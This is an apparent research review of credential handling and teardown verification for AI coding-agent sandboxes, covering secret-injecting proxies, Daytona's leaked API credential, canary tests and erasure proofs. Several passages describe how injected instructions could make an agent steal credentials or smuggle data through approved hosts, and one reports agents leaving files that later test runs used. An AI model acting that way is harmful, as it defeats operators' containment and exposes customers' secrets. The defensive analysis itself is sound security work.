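*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that tests every exit from the sandbox. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card, so every connection must go through a proxy on the host. The placeholder for each secret consists of `tkbox_`, the secret's name and 32 hexadecimal digits. The proxy replaces it with the real value in one header, and only when the host name matches exactly. On connections that it decrypts, the proxy blocks the placeholder everywhere else. It also removes the real value from replies, including Base64 and several other encoded forms. The proxy closes its connections as soon as the sandbox begins to shut down, so nothing can use a secret during teardown.

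### What the tests found

Ghosh's system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks in October 2026. In one, a test server received the real secret while the sandbox had only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in the wrong header.

Ghosh also ran 15 fuzzing programs, which feed software large numbers of malformed inputs, and found nine faults, since fixed. In the most serious, a request to an approved host could also name a second website in an unusual format. The proxy inserted the real secret, and a server that followed the second name could have passed the secret to the wrong site. Because of another fault, the proxy let some replies through without searching them for the secret. A proxy is itself complicated software that reads hostile input, and Ghosh hasn't yet tested whether a capable agent told to escape could find more faults.

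*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports that Corvic AI's researchers tested the company's own commercial vault with 16 probes from inside a sandbox. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the researchers found no key in the environment variables or in 12 common file locations. Three websites that repeat requests back returned no credential. All 16 probes gave the expected result, but 16 probes by the vendor can't establish how often such a system fails.

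One connection in the same test failed because the vault put the key in a header, while the service, a database of economic statistics, expected it in the web address. No secret leaked, but a developer in a hurry might respond to such a failure by putting the real key in the sandbox.

Few local sandboxes offer this protection. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs. Only Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel kept the agent's login credentials in a store outside the sandbox, and only Docker Sandboxes did the same for other secrets.

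There are few good figures on how much delay a broker or proxy adds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured a broker that approves changes to cloud infrastructure. The broker added 28.2 milliseconds to each Kubernetes change and 136.9 to each AWS change. About 105 of those 136.9 milliseconds were spent creating a short-lived AWS credential. A proxy that inserts a stored key skips most of that work. Cloudflare, whose proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox, calls the added delay "extremely minimal" but gives no number. Since a model often takes seconds to reply, even the AWS delay would rarely matter to an agent's user.

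Anthropic reports that its redesign cut the median wait for an agent's first output by roughly 60%. That gain comes from starting the model before the container is ready, so it doesn't measure the vault's speed.

### The Daytona credential

Even if a customer puts every secret behind a proxy, the platform may put a working credential in the sandbox. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a case in which a customer connected to a sandbox with Daytona's command-line tool or software library, and the request included the customer's own Daytona API credential. A process in the sandbox received the credential and kept it in memory.

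Daytona's default image also let any user run commands as administrator without a password, a setting the company had chosen for developers' convenience. Anyone with a shell in the sandbox could therefore read that process's memory and take the credential. A coding agent normally has a shell, so an injected instruction could presumably have made it do the same.

A thief would have had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox and could have made any API call the account could make. They could also have used one compromised sandbox to access all the organization's others, including their files, however well Daytona isolated them.

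A security researcher reported the flaw at 16:00 UTC on April 9, 2026. Daytona reproduced it by 18:15 and had fixed it in Europe by 20:36 and in the United States by 20:44. The proxy in front of the sandboxes now strips the credential from each request before passing the request on. This is better than removing administrator rights, because the credential is no longer in the sandbox's memory to be read. While working on the fix, Daytona found that the problem was broader than the researcher had reported, and it says the patch covers all of it.

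The flaw affected anyone who had connected this way before the fix, unless they used a custom image that didn't allow administrator access. Daytona found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but acknowledged that a thief's requests would look the same as the customer's in its logs. It told affected customers to replace their keys, including those in automated build systems, and wrote, "Don't treat this as precautionary." It also asked them to check their audit logs for activity they couldn't explain.

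That was sound advice, since destroying the old sandboxes would not have revoked the credential. Any memory snapshot taken before the fix could also have contained it. An ordinary credential proxy would not have helped, because it handles outgoing requests and this credential arrived on an incoming one.

### What is left to clean up

Some platforms need a credential in the sandbox by design. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that customers who run their own sandboxes give each one an environment key, which agent-written code can read. The key only permits connecting environments, so a thief could do far less with it than with Daytona's credential, but the operator still has to rotate or revoke it.

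The proxy also has to identify which sandbox sent each request. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, each Linux sandbox presents its own random token, so one agent can't use another's access. Claude Managed Agents also uses a token for this, and Pluto could not reuse it from a second container. If a proxy still accepted such a token after teardown, a thief could use the company's keys without seeing them. The operator therefore has to remove the sandbox's entry from the proxy when the sandbox ends.

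**Credentials in the repository.** A proxy doesn't protect secrets that arrive with the project's files. *Caging the Agents* reports an audit that found credentials in shell settings, in configuration files that any user could read, and in `.env` files in agents' workspaces. Tracekit Box leaves out `.git` and files with names that usually indicate credentials. It also won't start if any other file contains a known secret. A forgotten password in an ordinary source file would pass both checks.

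A project's tests may need its `.env` file, so leaving that file out of the sandbox can stop some ordinary work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* presents this as a tradeoff, because an agent that can read the file can also read it while following injected instructions.

Services often exchange one credential for another. For example, a program might send a stored password and receive a session token. Anthropic warns that such a token arrives in the sandbox unredacted, and advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault. A proxy that searches replies for known secrets might also miss the token, because it is new.

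Logging in from inside the sandbox causes the same problem. Prasakis notes that SideKernel's first login can briefly put Claude's credentials in the sandbox, before the software moves them to the Mac's password store and deletes the sandbox copy. The deleted bytes may remain on the sandbox's disk until that disk is gone.

**Signatures and databases.** AWS software doesn't send its secret key. It uses the key $K$ to compute a signature of the request $r$, in simplified form

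$$s = H(K, r),$$

and sends $s$. With a placeholder $P$, it would send $H(P, r)$, which AWS rejects. The proxy can't repair this by substitution, because $P$ doesn't appear anywhere in the request.

NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes a proxy for AWS requests that discards the bad signature and computes a new one with the real key. In the mode that also signs the contents, the proxy rejects requests over 10 MiB. For other kinds of signing, OpenAI tells customers to keep the key in their own application and offer signing as a tool.

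Databases often use their own protocols instead of HTTP. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* passes direct PostgreSQL, Redis and SSH connections through unchanged, so it can't add a password to them. 21st.dev's *Agents SDK* tells developers to use ordinary environment variables for such secrets, which puts the real value back in the sandbox. In that case, a short-lived database account is the safer choice.

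Even the coding agent's Git token could be hard to keep out of the sandbox. Git normally joins the token to a username and encodes both in Base64, so a proxy that looks for the unchanged placeholder wouldn't find it. The proxy has to decode the header first, or the operator has to make Git send the token in another form. The registry key should be easier, because many package managers send it unencoded.

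Placeholders can't replace data the task itself has to read, such as the rows of a customer spreadsheet that a script imports, so that data can still end up in snapshots and logs. An allowlist of hosts gives only partial protection against theft because, as Ghosh points out, some approved hosts fetch addresses on a caller's behalf. An agent could encode data in the address of a software package, and the approved host would pass it on to a server the attacker chose.

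### What the proxy adds

The company's secrets now sit in one place, which Jin and colleagues call a "high-value target". *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recounts a case from June 2024, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to its secret store and advised affected users to replace their credentials. The disclosure doesn't establish that every secret was stolen, but Hugging Face couldn't treat any of the exposed ones as safe.

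Credential stores protect their contents in different ways. Anthropic encrypts vault credentials before storing them and requires a signed request to retrieve one. The gateway described in *Credentials & Connections* keeps credentials in plain text unless the operator turns on a separate encryption feature.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox shifts most of the remaining risk from stolen keys to misused ones. The Corvic researchers used their own judgment to score eight threats out of 25, before and after adding their vault. The risk from connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it through a proxy. Changes a session made through the proxy, including any new keys, remain even after the session ends cleanly.

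Finally, whoever runs the proxy can read the traffic it decrypts. Pluto Security notes that Anthropic inspects all outbound web traffic from Managed Agents, and suggests that organizations with strict confidentiality rules decide whether this is acceptable before using the service. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only connections to hosts that receive a secret, which exposes less traffic but catches fewer leaks. Cloudflare lets customers view outbound requests and export the logs to a monitoring service. If those logs include what the agent sent, customer records could end up in that service.

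## How can anyone verify that teardown worked?

When a company deletes a sandbox, the provider usually sends a short confirmation. This is evidence only that the deletion command succeeded. The company needs separate evidence to claim that nobody can recover the data or that the credentials no longer work.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who can gather it |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion command succeeded | The provider's response, then a later check that the sandbox and its attached storage are gone | The customer through the provider's interface, the operator on the host |
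| Nobody can recover the data | A search of every place a copy could be, and evidence of how the provider erases storage | The customer for its own logs, snapshots and new sandboxes, but only the operator for freed disk blocks, swap files and backups |
| The credentials no longer work | A request with each old credential, which the server refuses | Anyone who kept a copy of the credential |

OpenAI's documentation describes deleting a session as a way "to request sandbox cleanup", so a successful response may mean only that OpenAI has accepted the request. A later check is still needed to confirm that the cleanup happened.

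Credentials are the easiest to check, and the customer can do it without the operator's help. The customer keeps a copy of the Git token, confirms before teardown that a harmless request with it succeeds, and sends the same request afterwards. Without the earlier request, a refusal might only mean that the token never had that permission. Some services take many minutes to apply a deletion, so the customer should keep trying for about half an hour and shouldn't treat a timeout as a refusal. A token bound to one container is harder to test, because after teardown only the operator can recreate the conditions under which it worked.

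A refusal is also no evidence about earlier use, which logs may not settle either, as Daytona acknowledged about its own leaked credential.

Showing that nobody can recover the data is much harder, because one surviving copy is enough to make the claim false.

### A canary test for the coding agent

A canary secret is a unique marker that a tester plants so that any surviving copy can be found. The company could plant a different one in each place where the coding agent's secrets normally sit:

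| Location | Canary | Where a copy might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | A working registry key with very little access | Snapshots, crash dumps, cached setup state |
| File | A working Git token in the repository's settings, and an invented customer in the spreadsheet | New sandboxes, snapshots, freed disk blocks |
| Process memory | A random string that the import script creates and never writes to disk | Full snapshots, swap files, freed memory |
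| Session log | A string that the agent prints | The log, monitoring services, the model provider's records, the agent's long-term memory |
| Output file | A string in the agent's diagnostic report | Stored artifacts |

Because the canaries differ, a surviving copy also identifies the route by which it escaped. The test would then go like this:

1. Generate the canaries at random and keep the list away from every system in the test. A search for a canary can itself end up in a log and turn up in the next search.
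2. Search for them while the sandbox is still running. If the search can't find a canary that is certainly there, a clean result later means nothing.
3. Destroy the sandbox and wait for any unfinished work to end.
4. Search new sandboxes, snapshots, caches, logs and stored files. The operator should also search the host's raw disks, swap files and backups.
5. Try the registry key and the Git token, expecting refusal.

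The company should write down in advance which copies it expects to find. If its policy is to keep session logs for 30 days, finding the printed string there counts as a failure only after those 30 days. It should also search for a few strings that it never planted, since a match for any of them would mean the search is faulty.

Searching new sandboxes is the weakest part of the test for a customer, who usually can't tell whether a new sandbox is on the same physical machine as the old one. If it isn't, a clean search of its disk is no evidence about the old disk. The customer can start many sandboxes immediately after teardown and hope that one lands on the same machine, or the operator can place one there. An outside auditor with access to the host would be better still, especially if the customer planted the canaries without telling the operator where.

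### Forced crashes and late writes

Teardown code usually runs after normal endings, so the test should include abnormal ones. The company could kill the sandbox in the middle of a task, or stop the harness just after it has issued a credential. It could also block the connection to the issuer so that revocation fails, and try to delete a session that the provider will not yet delete. Each case needs a deadline for cleanup. A cleanup program that takes ten minutes to notice an abandoned sandbox may be acceptable, but the company can't judge that unless it has set a deadline.

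The timing of the check also matters. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) show how a late write can make a reset ineffective. They replayed pairs of scripted runs, without a language model. The first run asked a local service to store a value, in some cases after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. The second run started with fresh task files but used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the first run's write changed the second run's result. This fell to 0 of 200 when they waited for the write to finish, restored the service and checked its value before starting the second run. It was also zero when each run had its own storage area in the service.

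These counts depend on delays the researchers chose, so they can't be used to estimate how often real sandboxes leak. They do show that a cleanup program can restore everything correctly and still fail if an operation the agent started earlier then writes to the same place.

Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" to catch such cases. Whenever an agent starts an operation or creates a resource that could outlast the run, the harness records which system is responsible for it, an identifier such as a job number, and the ways the operation could still change something. After the run, a program uses each identifier to check whether the operation has finished or the resource is gone. For the coding agent, the record would include a background upload and any access token the agent had created. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing remains, because the harness may have missed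 something.

### Why a text search misses copies

A search for a canary's exact characters can miss a copy that a program could easily read. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in measuring how much data eight agent frameworks leave on disk. In one LangGraph database, comparing raw bytes suggested almost no repetition, with each piece of content stored 1.01 times on average. Extracting the stored values and comparing those instead gave an average of 12.1.

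One cause was the database, SQLite, which splits long values across 4 KB pages with other data in between. Another was JSON, a text format that agents commonly use to store messages, which can replace some characters with codes. The name of an invented customer, Søren, might be stored as `S\u00f8ren`, which a search for "Søren" would not match. If the harness stores one JSON message inside another, the codes can themselves be encoded, and the researchers' own search only partially detected such copies.

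Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so the same canary can take three forms depending on where it starts. Compression is harder to handle because the compressed form of a canary depends on the text around it, so the tester has to decompress each file before searching it. If the file is encrypted, the tester has to decrypt it first.

A canary made only of ordinary letters and digits is easier to find because JSON encoding leaves it unchanged. But customer names can contain accents and files can contain line breaks, which JSON can change, so a test that uses only plain canaries would overstate how well the search works on real data. It's worth also planting canaries that contain accents and line breaks.

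Data can also survive in a form that a search for the canary would miss. *AfterDeleteBench* tested this with artificial secrets in an agent's memory. In one experiment, the complete secret was gone, but its parts remained in separate records along with a public rule for combining them. Three small language models reconstructed the secret exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. For long-term memory, the tester therefore has to search the files and also ask the agent about the canary in a new session.

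Asking an agent for the secret can miss copies too. In the main experiment, the researchers deleted the original message but deliberately left a summary that repeated its text. One direct question recovered the secret from the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had never received the secret never produced it, so the recoveries were not lucky guesses. In the remaining third, the summary still contained the secret, but the question didn't recover it or the scoring program failed to recognize a correct answer. The researchers found that such scoring errors could happen when they requested a different answer format from the one the program expected.

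### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the company runs the canary test $n$ times and never finds an unexpected copy. If the true rate of such copies is $p$ per trial and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean results is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

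The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 300 clean trials, the upper limit is about 1%, so an operator that runs 1,000 sandboxes a day could still be leaving residue from about ten of them. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the search finds every surviving copy. If it finds only a fraction $s$ of them, the limit rises to $3/(ns)$. With a search as unreliable as the single question in *AfterDeleteBench*, 300 clean trials would give a limit of 1.5%. The company can estimate $s$ by leaving copies behind on purpose and measuring what fraction the search finds.

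Independent trials are harder to arrange. If 300 sandboxes all start from the same cached image, a key left in the image will be in all of them, and a key that the setup script removed will be in none. For that fault, 300 trials reveal little more than one. It's better to spread the trials across machines, days and image versions.

The limit also applies only to the places searched and the conditions tested. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, all 50 pairs without a delay were clean, because the second run overwrote the first run's value when it started. A tester who ran only those pairs would have calculated an upper limit of about 6%, but the rate in the pairs with a delay was 100%. Crashes therefore need their own trials. If the company divides 300 trials equally among five kinds of crash, the limit for each kind is 5%.

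### What existing measurements cover

A published comparison of sandboxes may not test teardown, even if it looks like it does. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 probes on each of five products to see whether code in a running sandbox could learn facts about the host machine. The probes found no such facts in E2B or microsandbox, one in Arrakis, two in gVisor and ten in Daytona. The facts included the processor's model name and the server's total memory. None of the probes tested for data from an earlier sandbox, so E2B's result is not evidence that it erases anything.

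The comparison found residue by accident. Two disk probes on Daytona gave different results between runs, depending on whether the host still had network disks attached from earlier sandbox activity. In one run, a disk remained attached, though the new container did not list it. The researchers left open, for later work, whether a disk attached by one sandbox could become visible in another.

Daytona's sandboxes leaked the serial numbers of the host's drives, which would help with a canary test because a customer could tell when a new sandbox was running on the same machine as the old one. The microVM products hid those numbers, which is better for security but makes it harder for a customer to test for residue.

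Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring residue. They gave each run a new working directory and home directory, listed the files before and after, and counted what the framework had left. Across the ten tasks in their main test, where agents answered questions about 600 KB of documents, the frameworks kept an average of between nothing (SmolAgents) and 5.1 MB (LangGraph) per task. Text from the input files appeared about eight times in LangGraph's stored data. They also measured a business system, where one task left 79 MB of the framework's own data and 2.6 MB of finished work.

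These measurements describe the disk at the end of a run, before teardown. They indicate how much data teardown has to remove if the framework runs inside the sandbox. If the framework runs outside, as in Anthropic's redesigned service, destroying the sandbox would leave this data in place, and the operator would have to delete it separately. The study counted bytes and did not look for credentials.

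An incident cited by Casheekar and Tangirala is evidence that residue can change a later agent's behavior. The British AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent in a cyber-security test had left instructions and files behind, and that agents in later runs found and used them. This is a single incident from a test where agents were trying to break into systems, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

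Operators of agent tests don't always document enough for outsiders to check whether teardown worked. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public descriptions of ten such tests. Eight clearly stated what the reset covered or what was deliberately kept. None gave a clear rule for work that was still running when the agent stopped, although this didn't apply to two of the tests. Only one reviewer classified the descriptions, and the operators' private procedures may be better than the public descriptions suggest.

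### The evidence package in *AI Sandboxes*

Since no single test covers all three claims, a company needs to combine several kinds of evidence. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a package with six kinds of record. They designed it for judging experiments on AI systems, including robots and industrial controllers, but it fits a teardown test well:

| Record | What it would contain for the canary test |
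|---|---|
| Scenario | Which canaries the tester planted, and where |
| Platform | Versions of the image, harness and storage settings |
| Execution | Deletion responses, search results and refused requests |
| Ground truth | Copies left on purpose, and whether the search found them |
| Perturbation | The scripts that caused crashes and failed deletions |
| Governance | Retention rules, approved exceptions and who accepted the remaining risk |

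For an exposed credential, Singh and colleagues list as evidence the access policy, the token's permissions, the results of a scan for secrets and a record of key rotation. They also want evidence that a control worked during the run in question. By that standard, a rotation record should show that the server refused the old key.

Their rule for combining evidence is strict. Reviewers grade each necessary kind of support as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the whole claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade:

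$$L(D) = \min_{d} e(d),$$

where $D$ is the claim and $e(d)$ is the grade for each kind of support $d$ that it needs. Suppose the company has strong evidence that the sandbox is gone and that the Git token is dead, but nobody has searched the snapshots. Its evidence for the claim that "nothing usable remains" is then absent. It can still make the narrower claim about the token. The rule is sensible for a claim that one surviving copy can make false, but the grades are human judgments, and a "strong" result doesn't translate into a probability that the data is gone.

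### What an operator can prove

The customer can't inspect the host, so it has to rely on the operator for the claim that is hardest to verify. One common assurance is a sanitization certificate, a signed statement of which device was erased, when and how. Organizations that follow NIST's guidelines often keep these certificates. A certificate makes a named person accountable, but it usually covers a whole drive at the end of its life. For a sandbox that shared a drive with 20 others, a signed record that the operator had destroyed that sandbox's encryption key would be more useful, though the customer would still have to trust the signer, as with a certificate.

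Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust. Some server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software cannot read, and can sign a report on the software that the machine loaded. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how the hardware and startup software hash the firmware, kernel, container software and application as each loads, and how a key rooted in the chip signs the results. The machine also creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in the report, so the customer can send secrets over a connection that only that machine can read. Without such a report, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains, an operator could run the work unencrypted, or run a different program, and the customer could not tell.

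The customer gets the useful evidence about teardown before the work begins. The customer reads the published software, confirms that it erases memory and destroys its keys when it ends, and releases the secrets only to a machine that attests to running exactly that software. *PRISM* (2026), a research design for protected areas of memory, includes a suitable erasure step. A small trusted monitor fills the area with zeros before letting the operating system reclaim it, and the attestation report includes a hash of the monitor.

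Attestation identifies the software, but the customer still has to find out whether that software has bugs. Attestation also depends on the chip maker, because someone could forge the reports if the secret numbers in the chip leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. Apple designed the servers to keep no user data after they answer, and devices send requests only to servers that attest to running software Apple has published for inspection. This stateless design suits requests that take seconds, but a coding agent needs its files for the whole task. Its operator also usually wants a session log, which would remain even if the sandbox were stateless.

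### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure lets a device show that it has overwritten its memory, without asking anyone to trust its software. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), designed it for small devices such as sensors. The basic version works like this:

1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and sends them.
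2. The device writes them over everything it holds.
3. The device sends them all back, and the verifier compares them with the original.

Random data can't be compressed reliably, so the device needs all its memory to hold it. If the device has $n$ bits of memory and secretly keeps $k$ bits of old data, it has only $n-k$ bits left for the random string. Its chance of returning the whole string correctly is then at most

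$$\frac{2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 2^{-k}.$$

For a 128-bit key, that is about one in $10^{38}$. Later versions save time by returning a short calculated value instead of the whole string.

The proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and nobody has added more. The device must also have no outside help, because otherwise it could store the random string elsewhere and keep its old data. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this second requirement by allowing an outside helper if communication with it is relatively slow, which the verifier checks by timing the device's replies.

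Cloud sandboxes fit these assumptions badly. The host can give a virtual machine more memory, move its pages to disk, or store the random string on another server over a very fast network. Passing the test would therefore show only that the memory visible to the sandbox was full of random data. The host could still hold a snapshot. The operator could run the test on a whole physical machine, but only after moving every other customer off it.

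Scale is another obstacle. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 KB of memory. The protocols were practical, although they could take several seconds on slow devices. OpenAI's default sandbox has 4 GB, roughly 10,000 times as much memory as the largest device tested. Gil-Pons and colleagues also note that such protocols aim to remove malware, not to defeat advanced forensic recovery.

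### Why none of this rules out an earlier copy

Examining an erased disk can't show whether anyone copied its data beforehand. If an agent sent the customer spreadsheet to another server and the operator then erased the sandbox perfectly, the disk would be the same as if nobody had copied anything. A certificate or proof of erasure can't reveal the copy either, because it covers only the storage that the operator erased.

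Attestation can narrow down where data may remain, because it lets the customer check in advance that the software has no way to send data out. But an agent has to send data out to upload code, install packages and consult a model. The company can record everything the agent sends, though that creates another log to clean up.

Canary credentials can help reveal leaks after teardown. The issuer leaves a harmless credential active and raises an alarm whenever somebody uses it. An alarm after teardown is good evidence that someone copied the credential, but the absence of one doesn't rule out a copy, because a thief may not have tried it yet.
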